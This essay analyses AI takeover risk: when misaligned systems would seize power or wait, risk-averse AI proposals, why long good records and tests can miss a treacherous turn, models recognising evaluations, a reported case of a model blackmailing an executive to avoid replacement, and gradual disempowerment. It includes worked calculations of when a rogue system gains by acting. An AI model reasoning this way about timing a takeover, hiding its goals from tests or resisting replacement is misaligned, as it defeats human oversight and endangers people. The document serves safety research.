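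Tarsney (2025) takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He represents power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including results it can make more likely but not guarantee. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer a wider range to a narrower one if the wider range includes everything in the narrower one. If the wider range extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to prefer it, and will even run some risk to get it.

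Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. Suppose an AI faces four possible outcomes. It can either rule one out, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An "easy to please" AI that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth will rule out the fourth. A "hard to please" AI that likes only one outcome will raise its chance to one half, because ruling out another outcome would raise it only to one third. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what both kinds of agent would choose, so we need to know something about what they want to predict their behaviour.

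This matters much less if near-absolute power is available. An agent that can bring about almost any result with near certainty can satisfy either kind of preference, so such power will tempt most agents unless they are already doing very well or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world with many powerful rivals, Tarsney thinks the general usefulness of power may tell us little. In a ticking-time-bomb scenario, an invention that made near-absolute power attainable could therefore move us from conditions in which the theorems predict little to conditions in which they predict a lot.

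### Waiting or acting now

A system that would gain by going rogue today might gain more by doing so later. Suppose the port system now has a 70 per cent chance of success, just above its threshold of 67 per cent. The port plans to dismiss its night guards next year, which would raise the chance to 95 per cent. A patient system would wait and keep doing good work until then.

Waiting has its own risk, because people might retrain or replace the system first. Call the chance of this $r$, and suppose that the system regards it as no better than failure and values failure at zero. Leaving aside the value of another year's work, waiting is better if

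$$(1 - r) \times p_{\text{next year}} > p_{\text{now}}.$$

With these numbers, the system waits if $r$ is below about 26 per cent. If it thinks people will probably replace it, it acts now. At $r = 80$ per cent, waiting offers only a 19 per cent chance of success overall, so the system would prefer even an immediate attempt with a 20 per cent chance. Four out of five such attempts would fail, and people would learn that something was wrong.

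Frequent replacement may therefore reveal the danger while AI systems are still weak, but not if a system expects its successor to have the same goal. A port system that wants the port run in a certain way can leave the takeover to next year's model, just as Bostrom's AI that doesn't mind being switched off might deliberately make its engineers trust the next one. A system that wants high marks for itself can't rely on its successor in this way, because the successor's takeover wouldn't raise the original system's marks.

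An AI that cares little about the future has less reason to wait for a better chance to seize power, but it also has less reason to seize power at all, because most of the benefit comes later. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that weighs what it would lose by confronting people against the risk that they will shut it down. In this model, short-sighted AIs have no incentive to confront people, even when the risk of shutdown is considerable. Confrontation is worthwhile only for AIs that value the future highly enough and have little enough to lose from it.

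The same paper points out that people who expect an AI to turn against them will try to shut it down first. This could make matters worse, because an AI that expects to be shut down has a reason to act sooner. But acting early would lead to more attempts to seize power that are likely to fail, which people could stop and learn from.

It would be dangerous to rely on AI takeover attempts as warnings. In *risk averse ais*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant gives illustrative figures under which an AI would try to take over only if its chance of success were above 1 per cent. That is a large risk to run for the sake of a warning. The participant adds that governments might be convinced only by an attempt that got quite far, and such an attempt is more likely to succeed.

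All of this applies to systems that have considered taking power and decided to wait. In the version of the forty-year story without deception, no system is waiting. The systems might even act too early, with a fairly poor chance of success, if they had never considered that their chances might improve.

### Goals that are easy to satisfy

An AI system that already has nearly everything it wants has little to gain from seizing power. For example, a system that wants only a million high marks can get almost all of them by working honestly. But a system that wants as many marks as possible for as long as possible can always use more resources, such as another power station, to get more.

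But an easily satisfied system can still want security. Tarsney's easy-to-please agent wants power mainly as protection against the few outcomes it hates. Suppose the first system values getting its million marks at 100 and anything less at 0. It thinks it has a 95 per cent chance of getting them if it relies on people to let it earn them, and a 99 per cent chance if it takes control. Then $C$ is 95 and $S$ is 99, so it needs a 96 per cent chance of success before going rogue makes sense. If voters then start to demand a ban on such systems, and its estimate of the chance that people will let it earn the marks falls to 50 per cent, the threshold drops to 51 per cent, even though the system wants no more marks than before.

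The protection also depends on all of the system's motives. If it wants a million marks for itself but also has a faint wish to see high marks everywhere, the faint wish remains after the system gets its million. That wish would have little influence while a takeover was risky, but it could be decisive once a takeover was easy.

### Goals that avoid risk

A related idea is to give an AI system a strong dislike of gambling with resources. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Their main example is a system that values $w$ dollars at

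$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}.$$

The value the system gets from money never goes above 1, however rich it becomes. It thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it the resources of the whole universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. People offer to pay it for cooperating, but it thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that they will keep their word. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. That amount would give it 98 per cent of the maximum value, so its choice depends almost entirely on which option is more likely to pay. A system that valued every dollar equally would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe's resources.

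A system that is 10,000 times less averse to risk needs a payment 10,000 times as large, about $3.94 million, which a company might still be able to afford for very valuable work. But a system that is more averse to risk may prefer a small, nearly certain theft to a larger payment that people might not make.

The protection fails when the AI becomes more confident that a rebellion would succeed than that it would be paid. Forethought accepts that this could happen with extremely powerful systems, and sees more promise in reaching agreements with earlier, weaker ones. In a ticking-time-bomb scenario, this kind of risk aversion would delay a rebellion but might not prevent it. A bold system might rebel with a 20 per cent chance of success and fail, while a cautious one that was 99 per cent confident of being paid would wait until it was more than 99 per cent sure of success, when people would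 have almost no chance of stopping it.

A reader raised this objection on Forethought's newsletter, asking whether such systems would rebel only once nobody could stop them. The reply was that people could also pay a misaligned AI to reveal its misalignment, which would give the warning without the damage. This is a good answer if the AI accepts the offer while it is still unsure of winning. If it never accepts, people will have given up the warnings that a bolder system's failures would have provided.

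Risk aversion can also give a system new reasons to take control. A system that cares only about human welfare and is very risk-averse might refuse a useful instruction because it slightly raised the chance of a terrible future. Forethought says it might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Thornley and MacAskill expect risk aversion to have the opposite effect on most systems. A strongly risk-averse AI would rather use its pay to secure a little of what it values before a catastrophe, and so be fairly sure of making the catastrophe less bad, than take a smaller chance of preventing it. They still advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare.

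It is also uncertain whether an AI trained on small gambles would remain cautious when the prize was enormous. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared three ways of making language models risk-averse and found that the caution carried over only partly from low stakes to astronomically high ones. Even partial caution could be useful, since a system need not match the formula exactly to prefer a likely payment to a less likely conquest. But the researchers could not test the models with a real opportunity to seize power.

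## Why years of good behaviour prove little about new options

The obvious way to find out whether an AI system would misuse a new power is to test the system before giving it that power. The legal philosopher John Danaher called this the *safety test objection* to stories of AI catastrophe. In the version Yudkowsky quotes on Arbital, developers study an AI in a confined environment and release it only if rigorous tests suggest it is friendly.

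Bostrom argued that a hostile AI would behave well in confinement in order to get out. Danaher worried that, if so, no amount of evidence could rule out a later betrayal. Yudkowsky accepts this for evidence that a safe AI and a hostile one would both produce. Suppose a stranger is due to give someone a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that a con man could use to steal ten billion instead. On Tuesday the recipient repeatedly asks the stranger for a five-dollar bill and gets one every time. Both an altruist and a con man would hand over the bills, so the recipient has learned almost nothing about what the stranger will do on Wednesday.

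### A comparison with belief in God

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's answer to an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue against God's existence by saying that suffering that seems pointless, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, probably is pointless, and that a good and all-powerful God would not allow it. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little about what the suffering might be for. In Danaher's view, Bostrom rejects the inference from "seems safe" to "is safe" in the same way.

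Critics of sceptical theism say that it proves too much. A sceptical theist who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding would have to wonder whether the child's pain serves some greater good. Likewise, someone who takes the treacherous turn seriously might have to wonder whether a self-driving car is already waiting for a chance to turn on people. Danaher sees two opposite responses. One is to reject Bostrom's idea as absurd, much as people ignore Hume's point that past sunrises cannot guarantee another. The other is to accept it and conclude that people should stop AI research altogether and hope that no existing system has already turned.

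Yudkowsky thinks the comparison fails because one suspicion is easier to arrive at than the other. Anyone who imagines being a con man will soon think of cultivating a warm handshake, but nobody who imagined a benevolent creator, without knowing what the world was like, would predict malaria. He answers Hume by saying that we have no particular reason to expect electrons to change their mass on a given date, but we do have particular reasons to expect an AI to act differently once it has more options. He thinks the doubt can be overcome. He would accept evidence from an entrepreneur who had worn a thought recorder since birth, because the recording would include the first idea of fooling it.

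The con man illustrates only half of the problem, because he already knows what he will do on Wednesday. In the version of the forty-year story without deception, the systems are more like a cashier who has never thought of stealing and will get the key to the safe next month. His years of honesty are genuine, but he never had the key during them, so they are weak evidence of what he will do with it.

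### What a clean record measures

If a system fails on a fraction $f$ of days, its chance of getting through $n$ independent days without a failure is $(1-f)^n$. That chance drops below 5 per cent once $f$ is more than about $3/n$. So forty years of daily work without a failure (14,600 days) would justify 95 per cent confidence that the system fails on fewer than about one day in 4,900.

This record is impressive, but it is evidence only about days like the ones it covers. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing balls from a barrel. The draws support firm conclusions about the next ball from the same barrel, but they support conclusions about a second barrel only as far as the two are alike. If an opportunity to take over a power grid unnoticed comes up on one day in 100,000, there is an 86 per cent chance that it never came up in the forty years. If the takeover needs a machine that nobody has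 invented yet, the opportunity cannot have come up at all.

Now suppose the machine arrives and a share $q$ of future days offer the new option. Nothing is known about how often the system would fail on those days, so the most that the record supports is

$$\text{failure rate} \;\leq\; (1-q)\times\frac{3}{n} + q.$$

If $q$ is 1 per cent, the limit rises from 0.02 per cent to just over 1 per cent, about fifty times as high. Another forty good years before the invention would barely have lowered the new limit, because they would have reduced only the first term.

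The systems in the story had met thousands of new options before without turning on anyone, which would be strong evidence of safety if all new options were alike. After a thousand harmless options, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating the chance of something that has never happened, would put the chance that the next one is harmful at 1 in 1,002. This is a good reason to be relaxed about better batteries, but not about machines that replace the repair crews, because none of the earlier options allowed the systems to do without people. To judge which inventions are similar enough to be evidence about each other, people have to know why the systems behaved well, and they can't learn that from a list of good results.

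### Tests that can tell the difference

Bayes' rule shows how much a passed test should change someone's mind. For a system that is either safe or misaligned and waiting,

$$\frac{P(\text{waiting} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{waiting})}{P(\text{safe})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{waiting})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}.$$

Suppose we start with a 10 per cent chance that a system is waiting for new options before it misbehaves, and that a safe system passes every test. If a waiting system also passes every test, the results can't distinguish the two, and the chance is still 10 per cent after a million tests. If a waiting system would fail each test half the time, five passes multiply the odds of 1 to 9 by 1/32, which lowers the chance to about 0.35 per cent.

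The five results also have to be independent. Suppose there is one chance in five that a waiting system can recognise all the tests, in which case it passes every one:

| What a waiting system does | After 5 passes | After 20 passes | However many passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fails half the time, independently | 0.35% | 0.00001% | Approaches zero |
| Has a one-in-five chance of recognising every test, and otherwise fails half the time | 2.4% | 2.2% | Never below 2.2% |

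In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) imagine a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies are consistent both with generosity and with a plan to poison everyone, but nobody worries, because there was no reason to suspect her in the first place. They say the same of AI models, which millions of people use every day, often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch plotting to kill everyone. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares treat whatever models do as compatible with their own theory.

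The complaint has some force, because anyone who counts bad behaviour as evidence of danger has to count good behaviour as some evidence of safety. If there were a 10 per cent chance that a system was secretly waiting to misbehave, and a waiting system had a 5 per cent chance of giving itself away each year, forty clean years would reduce that 10 per cent to 1.4 per cent. But the calculation assumes that a dangerous system has a plan to hide. A system that behaves well only because it has no better option yet has no such plan, so watching it for longer won't expose the danger. And the cookies are reassuring partly because people know so much about colleagues from other sources, including their own experience of being one.

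### The King Lear problem

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, writes that an AI may behave well while people are in control, but it is hard to tell from this how it will behave when it is in control. He calls this the *King Lear problem*, because Lear had to give his daughters the kingdom to find out how they would treat him once they had it. Karnofsky wishes that testing AI were like testing cars, which engineers can crash on purpose in much the same way as they would crash on the road.

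Karnofsky also recalls the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. The company had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught this because they could test the cars on real roads and understand the device that switched the controls. But nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to overpower humanity to see what it does, and engineers still struggle to understand what happens inside a large model.

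A reader made a similar comparison in reply to Boaz Barak's July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, which argued that current models do not pursue hidden aims of their own. The reader wrote that employees sometimes put their careers ahead of their company and keep quiet about it, which does little harm because none of them ever gets a chance to become enormously rich at its expense. But if the company planned to copy one employee's mind and let the copies run all its research, it would vet that person with extreme care, and might reject a candidate over one old remark to a friend about putting career first.

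Barak replied that a model is not much like one employee with one career, since each copy does the task people give it. He would change his view if models showed the same long-term goal in every role. This test could catch a system with a secret plan, which might well reveal itself by, for example, covering up for another copy. It is less likely to catch a system with a proxy goal that good work still serves, since that system has no reason to act strangely in any role. In a note to the essay, Barak says he does not claim the present pattern will last as capabilities grow, but he believes careful monitoring would reveal a change.

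### Models that recognise a test

Karnofsky names another difficulty after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators exposed his doping more than five years after his last win. If developers train a model to deceive people less and then catch it less often, it may have become more honest or better at judging when it will be caught.

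In 2025 the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that mattered to a task. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably in a test. The researchers varied this belief and found that the model acted covertly less often if it thought it was being tested than if it did not. They could not rule out that recognising the tests accounted for part of the improvement.

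A model can behave very differently when it says it is being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test. A model's statement about what it believes may be wrong or insincere, so these figures do not measure the effect of the belief alone. They are still a reason not to treat the lower rate as the model's normal one.

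In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues measured how well models can spot a test. Given one transcript from a test and one from ordinary use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

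Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and broke into a real company to pass it. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would not do to actual people, so some alarming test results may exaggerate the danger. Whether recognising the test makes a model behave better or worse, the result is a poor guide to what it would do with a real opportunity.

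### Looking inside

A system's current goal partly determines what it would do with an option it doesn't have yet. Developers who could identify that goal would not have to wait for the option to appear before assessing how the system might use it.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) describes a simple detector trained on a language model's internal activity. In tests, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the model's deceptive answers and raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. If there were a 10 per cent chance that a well-behaved system was only waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, and a waiting system would set off such a detector 95 per cent of the time, a single clean reading would cut that chance to about 0.6 per cent. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not think the detector was good enough to be a robust defence.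 A capable system might also learn to disguise its thoughts. Bostrom suspects that it could do so very soon after first thinking of deception, while Karnofsky expects disguising thoughts to be quite a bit harder than behaving deceptively.

A lie detector would find nothing in a system that has no plan and tells no lies, so inspectors have to find out what the system counts as success. In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed scoring models would rate highly, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its goal. Three found it, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or its training data.

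The model also did things that its training had never rewarded but that it expected the scoring models to rate highly. Anyone who had discovered its goal could therefore have predicted behaviour that no earlier test had shown. People would need to make the same kind of prediction before a new invention arrived. But the researchers had planted this goal, partly by training the model on documents that described it, and the teams knew there was something to find. A goal that nobody intended may be much harder to recognise, especially if it is close to the intended one.

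### How the goal formed

Developers can check a system's training data to see which explanations of its good behaviour the record can't tell apart. In the video game, anyone who knew that the coin was always at the far right could have worked out, before it was moved, that a perfect score would not show whether the agent was seeking coins or running to the right. In the forty-year story, the developers could have searched for cases in which a bridge was in bad condition but received a high mark. If there were none, they would have had no evidence about whether the systems' goal was sound bridges or high marks.

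Anthropic's 2025 study of cheating on programming tasks supports this approach. The researchers told some of the models that cheating was acceptable. A record of how often each model cheated would not have shown which ones would misbehave elsewhere, but knowing what each had been told would at least have suggested that they might behave differently. Researchers are still a long way from predicting which goal a particular training process will produce, and they can search only for ambiguities they think of.

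### Handing over power in steps

Barnett and colleagues argue that no single sharp line separates harmless AI from AI that could take over the world. They point out that Microsoft, for example, is hard to control but cannot conquer anyone. They expect AI systems to pass through many such intermediate stages, where people can notice and correct problems as they did with cars and aeroplanes. Barak also favours releasing models widely while monitoring their use, because failures in a closed laboratory or a secret government project are more likely to go unnoticed.

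How much we can learn from a system's good behaviour as it gains power depends on when a misaligned system would start to misbehave. Suppose power grows in ten steps, each giving a system ten times as much as the one before, and a misaligned system is equally likely to start misbehaving at any of them. If the chance of misalignment was 10 per cent at the start, it falls to 3.2 per cent after seven steps without trouble. But if every misaligned system would wait for the last step, the chance is still 10 per cent after those seven steps.

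The incidents of 2026 support Barnett and colleagues on this point, since agents misbehaved long before they had any prospect of getting away with it, and developers learned something from each case. However, those agents were pursuing high scores on short tasks, and impatient systems are the easiest to catch in steps. For steps to be informative about a system that still needs people, developers would have to let it run something small without human labour, such as a remote mine with its own power supply and repair robots, and see whether it still looked after the few people living nearby.

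## How a prosperous society comes to depend on its AI systems' restraint

In the forty-year story, a few engineers notice the takeover but can do nothing, because all their tools run on the systems they want to stop. Society got into that position without anyone choosing it, as thousands of people over the decades each handed one more job to a system that did it better.

### Global vulnerability

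In Carlsmith's terms, people are in a *vulnerability condition* if, without active restrictions such as monitoring and computer security, one or more AI systems would have a rogue option with a real chance of success. The condition is *local* if the damage would be limited, as with a model that could tamper with its own training but not escape. It is *global*, the most serious form, if people could permanently lose control of their future.

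A society can be globally vulnerable even if a takeover would probably fail and all its AI systems mean well, just as a house without locks is vulnerable even in a town without burglars.

A society can depend on its AI systems' restraint even if no single AI is dominant. Suppose ten companies' AI systems each run a tenth of a country's power stations. None of them could take over the country alone, but they could agree to do it together. Each could also stop taking orders for its own reasons, and the country would still lose its electricity. Carlsmith thinks the world may well avoid a single all-powerful AI, but his hope depends on other powerful AI systems keeping any one of them in check, so people would be relying on those systems too.

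The danger therefore depends on how likely different companies' systems are to be misaligned at the same time. If a takeover needs two systems, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, the chance that both are is 1 per cent. If the companies use the same training method, which either works for both or fails for both, the chance is 10 per cent.

Some protection could come from sources other than the AI systems' restraint. People still own most of the world's infrastructure, they can verify some ordinary software, and an AI that looks for faults in code doesn't need long-term aims. But Carlsmith expects the default path to superintelligent AI to lead to some kind of global vulnerability.

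### How dependence grows

Suppose a city's water company has an AI system that suggests pump settings and chemical doses, and an engineer who approves or rejects each suggestion. Pipes burst less often and bills fall. After two years, the engineer has rejected 50 of the system's 10,000 suggestions, and a review finds that she was wrong to reject 45 of them. Requiring her approval costs money and makes the service slightly worse, so the company stops requiring it.

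The company no longer needs trainees, and students choose other careers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *anticipatory disinvestment*. It can begin before an AI can do the job, because students only have to expect that it soon will. If engineers work for forty years and their ages are evenly spread, a quarter remain thirty years after the last trainee joined. After forty years, no engineers are left to do the job or teach it.

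Meanwhile, the company rebuilds its network around the system. It buys pumps without manual controls, and the system balances the pressure well enough for the city to build suburbs that the old methods could not have supplied. Going back to engineers would have meant higher bills in the second year, but by the thirtieth it would mean cutting off the suburbs. The network also depends on a power grid and chemical suppliers that have made the same change, so the water company could not go back alone. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, a post on LessWrong, compares giving up such technology to living like the Amish, which most people never consider.

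People also stop understanding how the network runs. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that people are more likely to understand AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into setting up each one. But that work can be automated too.

Everyone in this example made a sensible decision given the evidence they had. A decision that makes sense for one company can also be bad for everyone else. Suppose that handing over a task saves a company $10 million a year but adds one in a million to the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the country $100 trillion. The expected cost to the country is $100 million a year, ten times the saving. But if the company would bear only a thousandth of the damage, its own expected cost is $100,000 a year, so it hands over the task.

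A company that refuses to hand work over to AI may lose business to one that does. Kulveit and colleagues add that regulation can increase this pressure, because employers must follow rules on pay, safety and social insurance for people, and few similar rules apply to AI. Dependence still isn't inevitable. Airline pilots, for example, still practise flying without the autopilot because regulators and airlines insist on it and pay for the training.

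### When dependence is the trigger

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a slow failure and a sudden one, and expects the two to interact. In the sudden one, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They score well because useful work is a good way to gain influence. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best strategy for gaining influence.

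Some failures happen along the way, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. People become good at stopping these failures while they are small, so they may never see a medium-sized one, which might have persuaded them to pay for expensive precautions.

Eventually, society could not recover if many automated systems failed at once. At that point, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from controlling what comes after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano thinks the collapse would probably start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, which would put others in situations unlike any in their training, and those would start to fail too. Not all of the failing systems would have to be seeking influence.

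In this account, the AI systems' chance of success rises because people have become less able to respond, so the systems don't need a new invention or greater intelligence. The decisions that made water cheap can therefore also set off the danger.

Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. If training makes small changes to systems that already work, a system might acquire roughly the right motives before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its scores. Still, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

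The takeover could also happen without a collapse. Military leaders might give an order one day and find that nothing happens, and that their attempts to fix this go through the same systems. One reader worried that Christiano's account could mislead people into imagining a takeover without armies. The reader wrote that every army worth anything would be robotic by then, so AI systems in conflict with people would have military force that people could not overcome.

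In a second story, from 2021, Christiano imagines a society that handles AI more competently than he expects ours to. When a factory's AI colludes with its auditors, people correct the accounts and penalise the AI. When drones in a war game hide the loss of a city by corrupting its communications, people add satellites and other checks. They successfully train AI systems to avoid anything that would look bad later. People become healthier and happier by every measure they have, and they build huge numbers of beautiful homes.

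These systems seek a world in which nobody ever reports a problem. After a while, people cannot tell whether a factory makes household goods or weapons without asking another AI. Some AI auditors always say everything is fine, while more sceptical ones always say something is wrong but cannot demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Finally, the systems take control of the sensors and fill the records with good news, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

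This is close to the forty-year story, but many people in Christiano's version know they are in danger. They carry on because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant. Christiano did not offer the story as his main forecast. He pictured its strangest period lasting about three years, and thought a much slower version would be significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems. The forty years in the other story should help for the same reason, but only if people use them to look for a problem that has not yet appeared.

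### Declines without a trigger

The slow failure in Christiano's 2019 essay comes from the difference between what is easy to measure and what people care about. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime, and AI can try far more ways to lower the reported figure than people can. A police force might end up hiding its failures and pressing victims not to complain. People correct such problems until the systems become too complex for them. Everyone may never agree at any one time that things have gone wrong, partly because people really do get richer for a while.

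Kulveit and colleagues describe a decline that doesn't require AI systems to have hidden goals. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or care how they voted.

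At first people might grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Every AI system might be doing what its owner asked, so an inspector looking for misaligned goals would find nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

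*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people still did a third of the work, employers and governments would still need them. Before they lost much power, people could also vote to tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence those votes, but it is hard to say how successful they would be.

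A decline can also leave society vulnerable to a sudden catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that gradually weaken society until a critical event causes a disaster. A shock that would have disrupted society for a week in year five might be fatal in year thirty.

### Warnings along the way

Karnofsky's story in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023) combines features of a time bomb and a decline. Companies catch AI systems faking data and stealing money, and train them to stop. The incidents become rarer because the systems learn to steal only when they can get away with it permanently.

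But then the warnings become harder to ignore. An AI robs a bank after the bank's own AI systems disable the security. An obscure AI-rights party takes over a small country, and companies build robot factories whose purpose nobody knows. Many people call for a halt, while others answer that rival countries would carry on. AI systems gradually run more companies and then whole countries, although Karnofsky says this could happen much more suddenly.

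| Account | Hidden danger | What ends the good years | Time bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's sudden failure (2019) | Systems that seek influence | Society can no longer recover from many failures at once | Yes |
| Christiano's second story (2021) | Systems that seek clean reports | The systems can control the sensors | Yes, though many people suspect it |
| Karnofsky | Systems that have learned not to get caught | Power shifts step by step | Partly |
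| Christiano's slow failure (2019) | Measures that drift away from what people want | Power shifts step by step | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | None needed | Power shifts step by step | No |

In a steady decline, people can look for warning signs, such as a falling share of income going to workers, and acting late is better than never acting. In a ticking-time-bomb scenario, however, all these signs may look good before the disaster, and a response that comes a year too late may achieve nothing.

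### Would institutions keep people in charge?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will take decades to transform society. It also predicts that people and organisations will mostly stay in control, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan compares this slow transformation to the electrification of factories, which required companies to reorganise. Laws and social norms also take time to change.

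In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi object to forecasts that assume AI will dissolve human institutions. For example, a hospital's rules about who may sign prescriptions don't disappear when software starts to write better prescriptions. Competition can also encourage caution, since customers will soon leave a bank whose AI loses their savings, and the bank may lose its licence.

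The economic figures so far fit this view. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that American economic growth has been average and unemployment is below 5 per cent. Employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

But these figures are a poor guide to who makes decisions. If loan officers keep their jobs but approve whatever an AI recommends, unemployment doesn't change. OpenAI's researchers each run more agent work in a day than anyone could carefully review, but an AI company isn't typical. Comparable figures for banks, hospitals and government departments are hard to find.

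*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the two sides may agree more than they seem to. It takes Narayanan to expect AI that can replace people in much of their work within a few decades, though its author worries about having misunderstood his view. If this reading is right, Narayanan disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues more about how fast AI will replace people than about whether it will.

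A slow transition gives people more time to write good rules, but during that time they may also forget how to manage without AI. Competition and legal liability penalize failures that somebody notices, and a system may cause few of these while it can still achieve its goals through good work. Jobs in AI control keep people in charge only if the workers can understand what a system is doing and can refuse it without unacceptable losses.

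Kapoor and Narayanan's most useful proposal is *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They point out that automated tools have found software faults on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone, including criminals, could download many of them, but defenders used them to make software safer. In the sudden failure Christiano describes, AI systems would have much less reason to turn on a society that could recover from many breakdowns at once.

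Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many parts of government to work well together, which the United States is bad at. They also want AI to help test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, which would be valuable but could make those places more dependent on AI. The water company could find out how dependent it is by switching its AI off for a day and having its engineers take over, and it would be wise to do this while it still has engineers.

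## How the risk adds up over time

The *hazard rate* is the chance of catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened before. In a ticking-time-bomb scenario, it is the chance that a misaligned AI system gains a dangerous option that year and uses it successfully. If the rate is $h$ every year, the chance of catastrophe within $T$ years is

$$1-(1-h)^T.$$

If the chance of catastrophe were, for illustration, 0.5 per cent a year, the total chance would be 39 per cent over one century and 63 per cent over two. Even so, a society facing this risk would probably get through the first forty years without a catastrophe, because the chance of one in that time is only 18 per cent.

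*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same model to AI agents working on long tasks. In this model, the risk reaches 20 per cent in about a third of the time it takes to reach 50 per cent. At a hazard rate of 0.5 per cent a year, the risk reaches 1 per cent in two years, 20 per cent in about 45 years and 50 per cent in about 138 years.

### If the rate changes

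The hazard rate would probably change over a century. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth under advanced AI, includes a case in which nobody reduces the risk and the rate rises with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows by a steady percentage in that case, the rate goes up by the same amount every year. But the rate could also fall as people learn to build safer systems.

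| Yearly hazard rate | Risk over 40 years | Over 100 years | Over 200 years | With no end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at zero and rises by 0.01 percentage points a year | 8% | 39% | 87% | 100% |
| Stays at 0.5% | 18% | 39% | 63% | 100% |
| Starts at 0.5%; falls to a half after 20 years, a third after 40, a quarter after 60, and so on | 11% | 17% | 22% | 100% |
| Starts at 0.5% and halves every 20 years | 10% | 13% | 14% | 14% |

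In the long run, how fast the rate falls matters more than where it starts. In the third row, the rate keeps falling, but so slowly that catastrophe is still certain in the end. In the last row, there is an 86 per cent chance that catastrophe never happens. *Survival Strategies* (2008) explains that if the risk shrinks by a constant factor every year, an endless future is only as dangerous as some finite number of years at the starting rate. In the last row, that number is about 29.

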